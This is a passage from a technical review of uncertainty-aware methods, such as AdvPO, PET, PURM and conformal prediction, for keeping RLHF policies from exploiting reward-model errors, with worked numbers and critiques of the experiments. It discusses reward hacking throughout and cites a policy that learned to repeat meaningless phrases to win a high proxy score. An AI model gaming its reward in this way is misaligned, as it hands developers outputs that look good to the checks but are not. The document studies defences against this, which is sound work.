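They then trained 7-billion-parameter policies with reward models fitted to human preferences. GPT-4 compared the responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts differed or it called a tie. The table gives AdvPO's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts to summarize.

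| Opponent | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +11.0 | +57 |
| PPO with reference responses | +10.5 | +16 |
| Same uncertainty estimate, separate penalties | +11.5 | +37 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, separate penalties | +12.5 | +57 |
| Ensemble of five adapters, separate penalties | +46.5 | +68 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | +6.0 | +57 |

AdvPO beat every opponent, but on summaries much of its advantage seems to come from the reference responses. Its lead over PPO fell from 57 points to 16 when PPO used them too, and AdvPO without them lost to the full version by as much as plain PPO did. The 16-point lead was measured on 100 posts and has a standard error of almost 10 points.

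The experiment also doesn't show whether the single adversary is better than separate penalties. Zhang and colleagues mention no reference responses for the version with separate penalties, so it probably differs from full AdvPO in both the form of the penalty and the use of references. That version lost to full AdvPO by a smaller margin than AdvPO without references did on summaries, but by a larger margin on dialogues.

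#### How to choose the radius

Zhang and colleagues chose b by search. In theory, b follows from the probability that the set contains the true weights, but they found it hard to decide in advance which probability would work best for a dataset. They tried b² = 1, 5, 10 and 15 (b from 1 to about 3.9) and kept the value that stopped uncertainty from rising late in training and gave the highest average reward on validation prompts.

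This procedure doesn't need a gold model, which makes it more practical than most searches for k. But the validation reward comes from the same reward model that may be wrong, so only the uncertainty curve can indicate that a high reward is false. An error that the last layer can't represent would not appear in the validation reward or the uncertainty curve.

### Pessimism in the training of the reward model

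Another approach lowers suspicious scores before policy training begins. In pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and repeat these steps:

1. Sample n responses to a prompt and pick the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Sample a reference response from the starting policy.
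3. Update the reward model to reduce the first response's lead over the second, while still fitting the human comparisons.

The reward model r minimizes

average score of the selected responses − average score of the references + ν · L(r),

where L(r) is the usual loss on the preference data and ν sets its weight. (Xu and colleagues call this weight β, but it isn't a KL coefficient.) Reducing a score is expensive where human comparisons support it and nearly free where they don't, so the method mostly deflates unsupported high scores. It needs neither an ensemble nor a σ.

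An adversarial method normally has to train a new policy after every change to the reward model r. Best-of-n sampling avoids this, because picking the sample with the highest r already gives the highest average r that any way of choosing among n samples can achieve.

The weight ν now determines the degree of caution, and a smaller ν means more of it. If the reward is linear in fixed features and changes only a little, the loss is roughly quadratic around its minimum. Writing H for its curvature, the update lowers a fixed policy's lead over the references by

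gᵀH⁻¹g / ν,

where g is the difference in average features, as in AdvPO. The numerator is proportional to an estimate of the variance of that lead. PET therefore resembles a variance penalty with a coefficient proportional to 1/ν, whereas AdvPO resembles a lower confidence bound. In the terms of the previous section, ν is a price for distorting the reward model and b is a budget.

Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a particular ν, but that value depends on a limit R on reward size and on a measure of how many reward functions the network can represent. Raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies the prescribed ν by about 1,600. In their experiments, they set 1/ν to 0.1, following the original DPO paper, where the corresponding coefficient controls the distance from the starting model.

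The tests of PET used summaries of Reddit posts and 1-billion-parameter models. A 32-billion-parameter language model judged how often the results were better than summaries written by people. With best-of-64 sampling, PET raised this win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. Changing n had no clear effect, since the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.2% for n from 16 to 128. The next table shows the results with PPO.

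| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a useless policy and the pessimistic one to a good policy. PET therefore didn't need β in this experiment, but it introduced ν. PET's win rate against people was only 0.6 points higher than that of ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, but its summaries won 57.2% of direct comparisons with that policy's.

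The theorem doesn't explain the PPO result because it covers only policies that choose the best of n samples. For n = 64, such a policy can move at most 3.2 nats from its starting point, while the PPO policy moved 114. Experiments would be needed to show whether ν = 10 is also cautious enough for a larger policy or a longer run.

### Dividing by the uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the mean by a measure of uncertainty instead of subtracting one. The score of an action is

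μ / (1 + s · (a₁σ_m + a₂σ_h)),

where σ_m is the disagreement within an ensemble of value estimates and σ_h the disagreement among human annotators. There are three coefficients, the overall strength s and the weights a₁ and a₂. Singha used s = 2 and a₁ = a₂ = 0.5, so the mean is divided by 1 + σ_m + σ_h.

To compare this with μ − kσ, suppose that the annotators agree and write t for s · a₁. The formula then subtracts μ · tσ/(1 + tσ) from the mean, which corresponds to a width of

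k = tμ / (1 + tσ).

The implied width grows with the mean score, so the same disagreement lowers the score of a highly rated response more. Singha argues that division avoids the abrupt cutoffs and negative scores that subtraction can produce. When the mean is positive, the score does fall smoothly and stay positive.

When the mean is negative, however, uncertainty raises the score. With t = 1, a mean of −2 becomes −1 when σ is 1. Singha's proofs therefore assume that the mean isn't negative. Training a reward model on comparisons doesn't guarantee this, because it leaves the zero point arbitrary. With t = 1, response A from the earlier example scores 1.19 and B scores 1.41, so B ranks higher. Subtracting 2 from every reward before adjusting for uncertainty leaves all the Bradley–Terry predictions unchanged, but A then scores −0.13 and B −0.47, so A ranks higher. The strength t, like λ, also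 depends on the units of the reward.

The experiments used small grid worlds and two simulated walking robots, not language models. In the grids, an agent could collect 10 points at a goal or 4 points at trap cells that the true objective penalized. On the largest grid, Singha's rule reduced the number of trap visits in the last 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274, a 93.6% reduction.

This is weak evidence for the formula, because the simulated annotators' ratings revealed where the traps were. One of the three annotators gave ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so σ_h was high where the agent needed to be careful. On the smallest grid, the rule without σ_h still reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4, while the full rule reduced them to almost none. The returns are also hard to reconcile. The average true return of −4.0 is what an agent would get by wandering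 for all 40 steps and losing 0.1 on each, but the average observed return of 9.1 is about what it would get by walking straight to the goal.

The strength s still needed tuning. The agent sometimes returned to the traps when s was below 2, and values above 10 made it explore less. Singha names the fixed coefficients as a limitation and suggests learning them.

### The choice that remains

| Rule | Formula | What someone still chooses |
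|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | lowest of r₁, …, r_K | number of models K |
| Median | middle value of r₁, …, r_K | the middle rank, which means no penalty on average |
| Quantile reward | q-quantile of the predicted ratings | level q |
| Exponential utility | average of −e^(−ar) | risk parameter a |
| Weight averaging (WARM) | score from the average weights θ̄ | number and variety of training runs, with no penalty for disagreement |
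| AdvPO | ŵ · g − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g) − β · KL | radius b, reference responses and β |
| Pessimistic fine-tuning (PET) | minimize the selected responses' lead + ν · L(r) | weight ν, number of samples n and reference policy |
| Reciprocal discount | μ / (1 + s · (a₁σ_m + a₂σ_h)) | s, a₁, a₂ and the zero point of the rewards |

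## Can calibrated uncertainty estimates supply the width?

If σ matched the errors that reward models make, a developer could choose how often the lower bound may fail and calculate the width from that rate. An ensemble's σ leaves out errors its members share, so researchers have looked for better estimates of σ and for ways to correct a poor estimate with held-out data.

A developer can make this correction with, for example, 99 responses whose true rewards r* are known. For each response, (μ − r*)/σ is the number of standard deviations by which the mean overstates the reward. The developer sorts these ratios in increasing order and uses the 95th as the width k. The lower bound μ − kσ should then be no higher than the true reward for about 95% of similar responses. This method doesn't require normal errors or a correctly scaled σ. If every σ is half as large as it should be, every ratio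 doubles, and so does k.

But preference data contain no true rewards, only the winner of each comparison, so calibration has to be checked indirectly.

### Measuring calibration with comparisons

The usual check compares predicted win probabilities with actual win rates. It sorts the predictions into bins and computes the expected calibration error (ECE),

ECE = Σ (share of comparisons in the bin) · |actual win rate − average prediction|.

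Here is an example with 100 held-out comparisons:

| Comparisons | Average prediction | Actual win rate | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 56% | 0.020 |
| 30 | 75% | 70% | 0.015 |
| 20 | 90% | 80% | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.055, so the predictions are off by 5.5 percentage points on average.

A low ECE says nothing about σ, because the predictions depend only on the difference between two means. Multiplying every σ by ten would leave the ECE unchanged. *RewardUQ* therefore also measures the calibration of the bounds. The lowest plausible probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

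logistic(μ₁ − μ₂ − k(σ₁ + σ₂)).

The bound calibration error is computed like the ECE, but a bin counts only if this lower bound is above the actual win rate. If σ is 0.3 for every response in the example, the bounds avoid any error at widths of at least 0.27, 0.42 and 1.35 in the three bins. The most confident predictions need the widest bound, and those are the predictions that optimization favours. (With only 20 comparisons in that bin, the evidence is thin. A model whose 90% predictions were exactly right would still see 16 or fewer wins about 13% of the time.)

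Any width above 1.35 also has an error of zero. At k = 10, the lower bound for a predicted 90% would be 2%, which is useless but counts as perfectly calibrated. This metric can show that a width is too small, but not that it is too large.

Both metrics describe the responses in the test set, and a trained policy's responses may no longer resemble those. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example in which a policy, after long training against one reward model, answered a question about generous companies by repeating "quality and quality and ensure compliance". The reward model gave this answer 7.1 and the gold model gave it −0.9. Ordinary preference data contain hardly any text like this, so good calibration on those data is little evidence of good calibration on such text.

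### Four estimators compared

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models. It covers four methods:

| Method | Where σ comes from | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of scoring networks | 20 small networks on one fixed language model | 2 |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 adapters | none stated |
| DPO with dropout | 20 random choices of which units to switch off in one model | 2 |
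| Bayesian linear layer | a formula for the posterior of one scoring layer | 0.5 |

The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, and repeated the training on two other datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They tested the results on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning. They started from general Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from versions with up to 8 billion parameters that another team had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

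To rank the methods, they call a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals, μ ± kσ, don't overlap. With T correct and F incorrect predictions, of which C_T and C_F are confident, the score is

C_T/(T + aF) − C_F/(F + aT).

They set a to 0.2. Unlike the bound calibration error, this score does penalize bounds that are too wide, because wide intervals overlap and leave few confident predictions. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 predictions are correct, and that widening the bound reduces the confident ones as follows:

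| Width | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Score, a = 0.2 | Score, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 80 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 300 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The best of these widths is 0.5 with a = 0.2 but zero with a = 1. A developer could use the score to choose k, but would then have to choose a.

The Bayesian linear layer scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of scoring networks on UltraFeedback. The base model mattered more than the method. Starting from a model already trained on preferences helped most with the two methods that keep the language model fixed, since they can't improve its representation of a response. Larger models scored better, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. ECE was mostly below 0.10. The bound calibration error was mostly below 0.04 but rose sharply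 for the ensemble of scoring networks at 32 billion parameters.

These results don't supply a width. The researchers fixed the widths in advance, then searched for training settings that gave good calibration and a high score at those widths. They also didn't train any policies, so it remains unknown whether a better score leads to a better penalty.

### A Bayesian reward model

Yang and colleagues get an uncertainty estimate from a single reward model. They train an adapter in the usual way, then approximate the posterior over its weights by a normal distribution centred on the trained values. This is called a Laplace approximation. If H is the curvature of the training loss and v is the variance of the prior on each weight, the covariance of the posterior is

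Σ = (H + I/v)⁻¹.

The variance of a response's score is then σ² = gᵀΣg, where g measures how much the score changes with each weight. The variance is small if the preference data tightly constrain the weights that most affect this score, and large if they don't.

For unfamiliar responses, the size of σ depends on the prior. Suppose one direction in weight space has a curvature of 99 and the data don't constrain another at all. With a prior variance of v = 1, a response that depends only on the first direction has a σ of 0.1, and one that depends only on the second has a σ of 1. Raising v to 4 barely changes the first response's σ but doubles the second's. Doubling the prior's standard deviation therefore has the same effect on unfamiliar responses as doubling the penalty coefficient k.

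Yang and colleagues used the best-of-n set-up of Coste and colleagues, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt and a reward model of 70 million parameters. They tried both the lower confidence bound and the variance penalty, with coefficients of 1, 3, 5 and 10, and later up to 30. Without a penalty, the gold score eventually fell as n grew, and both penalties improved it considerably. The variance penalty was perhaps slightly better, and it worked better with very large coefficients. That would make sense if most values of σ were below 1, where σ² is smaller than σ. For a response with σ = 0.1, a coefficient of 30 subtracts 3 under the lower confidence bound but only 0.3 under the variance penalty.

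These widths don't make sense as error rates. Under a normal posterior, a bound with k = 5 fails about three times in ten million, and one with k = 10 fails less than once in 10²². If widths like these are useful, σ is either much too small or only a rough signal of which responses to distrust.

Yang and colleagues also combined their method with an ensemble, and the combination did better than the ensemble mean. They assume the members' errors are independent, so five models with equal σ give a combined standard deviation of 0.45σ. That figure doesn't account for the disagreement between the five means or any error the models share.

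### Overlap instead of standard deviation

The *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM) is trained to output a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ, its uncertainty, for each response. The predicted probability that response 1 beats response 2 is the average of logistic(z), where z is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². A smaller σ raises the likelihood of the data when the predicted winner is correct, and a larger σ raises it when the prediction is wrong, so the network learns to output a larger σ where it is often wrong.

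A single comparison can't determine the scale of this σ. A reward gap of 1 with no uncertainty predicts a 73% win rate, and so does a gap of 2 if z has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Only patterns across many responses can distinguish these two cases.

PURM doesn't penalize σ directly. It measures how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

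√(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

This overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that are far apart. The uncertainty u of a response is its average overlap with up to a million recent responses, and the training reward is μ − λu. This λ isn't comparable with a variance coefficient, since u never exceeds 1.

Overlap depends on the mean as well as on σ, so the penalty shrinks as a response's mean moves away from those of the stored responses. Suppose all the stored responses have a mean of 0 and a σ of 0.5, and λ is 10. A new response with the same σ and a mean of 1 has an overlap of 0.61, so its reward is −5.1. If its mean is 3, its overlap is only 0.01 and its reward is 2.9. The penalty has increased the difference between the two rewards from 2 to 8. Real responses have more varied means, which weakens the effect, but a policy that reaches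 extreme scores could still avoid much of the penalty unless σ rises too.

In the experiments, PURM was nevertheless the best of the methods tested. The researchers trained a policy with 3 billion parameters by PPO and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's. Some of the results are:

| Reward | Best win rate | Training steps to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
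| Ensemble mean | 47.0% | 896 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 47.8% | 896 |
| Worst-case rule | 50.3% | 896 |
| PURM, λ = 10 | 54.7% | 960 |

Each win rate is the highest point of a training curve, so some of it is luck. The variance penalty again did about as well as the ensemble mean.

Training with λ = 0 gave about the same results as a single ordinary reward model, and with λ = 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Subtracting λσ instead of λu did worse than PURM, but the researchers don't report tuning a separate coefficient for σ. If they used λ = 10 for σ too, they compared PURM with an extremely wide bound.

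They also tested whether u reflects label noise. As they flipped more of the training labels, u rose until half were flipped, then fell. This is the right pattern for label noise, but it means that a model trained mostly on flipped labels has low uncertainty even though it prefers the wrong response. Low uncertainty therefore shows that the labels are consistent, but not that they are correct.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

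The calculation with 99 ratios is an example of conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into intervals with guaranteed coverage. For n calibration responses and an accepted failure rate δ, k is the ratio with rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If the calibration responses and a new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable, the new response's ratio is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1. It therefore exceeds k with probability at most δ.

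The guarantee holds for any reward model and any σ, but only on average over responses. If 90% of responses are ordinary and the bound always holds for them, it can fail for half of the unusual ones and still hold for 95% of responses overall. If an optimizer favours unusual responses, the bound would then fail for much more than 5% of the responses it produces.

#### Using ratings

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses datasets with numerical ratings in place of true rewards, which are unavailable. The reward model predicts several quantiles of the rating, and a held-out fifth of the training data determines how wide the interval must be to contain 90% of the ratings. Under stronger assumptions, including that the predicted quantiles approach the correct ones, the 90% coverage also holds for almost every individual response as the held-out set grows.

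Predictions with narrow intervals were more accurate. On a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the mean squared error was 0.387 for the half of the responses with the narrowest intervals, compared with 0.611 for a random half. The intervals therefore rank responses well by how accurate their predictions are, but this result doesn't show that the intervals have the right width.

The policy is then supposed to learn less from responses with wide intervals. The weighting formula divides the width by 1.64 to get the standard deviation of the noise, but a 90% interval for a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the noise variance comes out four times too large. If signal and noise both have a variance of 1, a response should get a weight of 0.5 but gets 0.2. The experiments stop before policy training, so they don't show whether this error affects the policy.

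#### Using only comparisons

The method in *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) needs no ratings. It trains a first policy with DPO and uses that policy's predictions to build a set of plausible outcomes for each pair of responses. The set may contain one possible winner or both, and it misses the actual outcome with a probability of at most γ. The method then keeps every reward gap under which the Bradley–Terry model gives the outcomes in the set a probability of at least 1 − γ/δ.

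The true gap is then outside the kept range for at most a share δ of pairs. Whenever it is outside, the set misses the outcome with probability above γ/δ, so if this happened for more than a share δ of pairs, the average miss probability would exceed γ.

With δ = 0.30 and γ = 0.04, a set with a single winner implies a reward gap of at least log(0.26/0.04) ≈ 1.87, or a win probability of at least 87%. Ordinary DPO keeps pushing that probability towards 100%, while the cautious version stops at 87%. If the set contains both outcomes, any gap is possible, and training favours equal probabilities.

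This guarantee requires both exchangeable data and a correct Bradley–Terry model. If the actual win probabilities differ from the model's by 4 percentage points on average, the limit on the failure rate rises from 30% to 60%. Liu and colleagues also prove that the caution introduced by the sets can bias the policy, no matter how many unlabelled examples it trains on.

Their method helped most with noisy labels. After they flipped 20% of the labels, ordinary DPO's test accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1% between the fourth and eighth passes through the data, while their method's accuracy stayed near 57.4%. Users still have to choose both γ and δ. In a test on human comparisons with δ = 0.30, accuracy ranged from 59.4% to 60.6% across seven values of γ.

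Neither method produces a width for the lower confidence bound. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) does not produce one either, and instead uses conformal uncertainty to weight the training loss.

### Coverage after the policy changes

Policy training breaks exchangeability because it changes which responses the model writes. If the new policy makes some responses up to w times as probable as before, a failure rate of δ can grow to w · δ. For best-of-n sampling, w is at most n, so a 5% failure rate can reach 100% with 20 candidates. Keeping the failure rate to 5% with 100 candidates requires calibrating at 0.05%, as with the union bound, and that takes at least 1,999 responses with known rewards.

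PPO is harder to cover because, for rewards between 0 and 1, w can reach the factor e^(1/β) from the earlier theorems. At β = 0.1, the same calculation requires about 440,000 calibration responses. These figures are worst cases, since the failures need not fall on the responses that the policy comes to favour. But a policy that exploits reward-model errors moves towards the responses where the failures occur.

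Recalibrating on the new policy's responses restores the guarantee for that policy, but only until training resumes. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that the conformal guarantee holds for a policy fixed in advance but not for one selected using the intervals, because that policy depends on the calibration data.

Their own method controls the policy instead of the interval. It starts from a policy known to be safe, a record of which of its responses break some rule, such as a ban on false claims, and a violation rate the user will accept. It estimates the violation rate of a new policy by weighting each recorded response by how much more probable the new policy makes it. If 10 of 1,000 recorded responses break the rule and the new policy makes each of those five times as probable, the estimate is 5%. The method searches for the highest limit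 on this probability ratio that keeps the estimate, plus a safety margin, within the acceptable rate. It enforces the limit by rejecting some of the new policy's responses.

The resulting guarantee covers a policy chosen with the calibration data, under some assumptions about how stable that choice is. It limits how far the policy may move, so it serves the same purpose as the KL coefficient β, not k. It also requires direct observations of harm, which a reward model's score can't replace.

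### The error rate and the scale

A width combines two choices that a grid search doesn't separate. If the errors are normal and centred on zero, then

k = s · z,

where z depends only on the accepted failure rate and s is the size of a typical error divided by σ. A width of 2 means a failure rate of 2.3% if s = 1, but 16% if s = 2. Two developers who both use k = 2 may therefore be accepting very different risks.

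Choosing a failure rate is a value judgement. A developer of a medical assistant may accept a duller answer to avoid a harmful one, while a developer of a story-writing tool may not. Calibration data can show how much average quality is lost at each rate, but not which rate is acceptable. A developer who cares only about average quality doesn't need a failure rate, only the coefficient c from the earlier argument for the bound.

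The scale s is a property of the reward models, so the developer could in principle estimate it from data. The developer would collect human comparisons between the current policy's responses and reference responses, then find the smallest width at which the lower bounds agree with the observed win rates. In the earlier example, the bin with predictions of 90% required a width of 1.35. With 400 comparisons in that bin instead of 20, the standard error of the win rate would be 2 percentage points, which would put the width between about 1.1 and 1.6.

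That estimate would apply to one stage of training, so the developer would have to repeat it as the policy changed. A single value of s also works only if the errors grow in proportion to σ, and shared errors may not.
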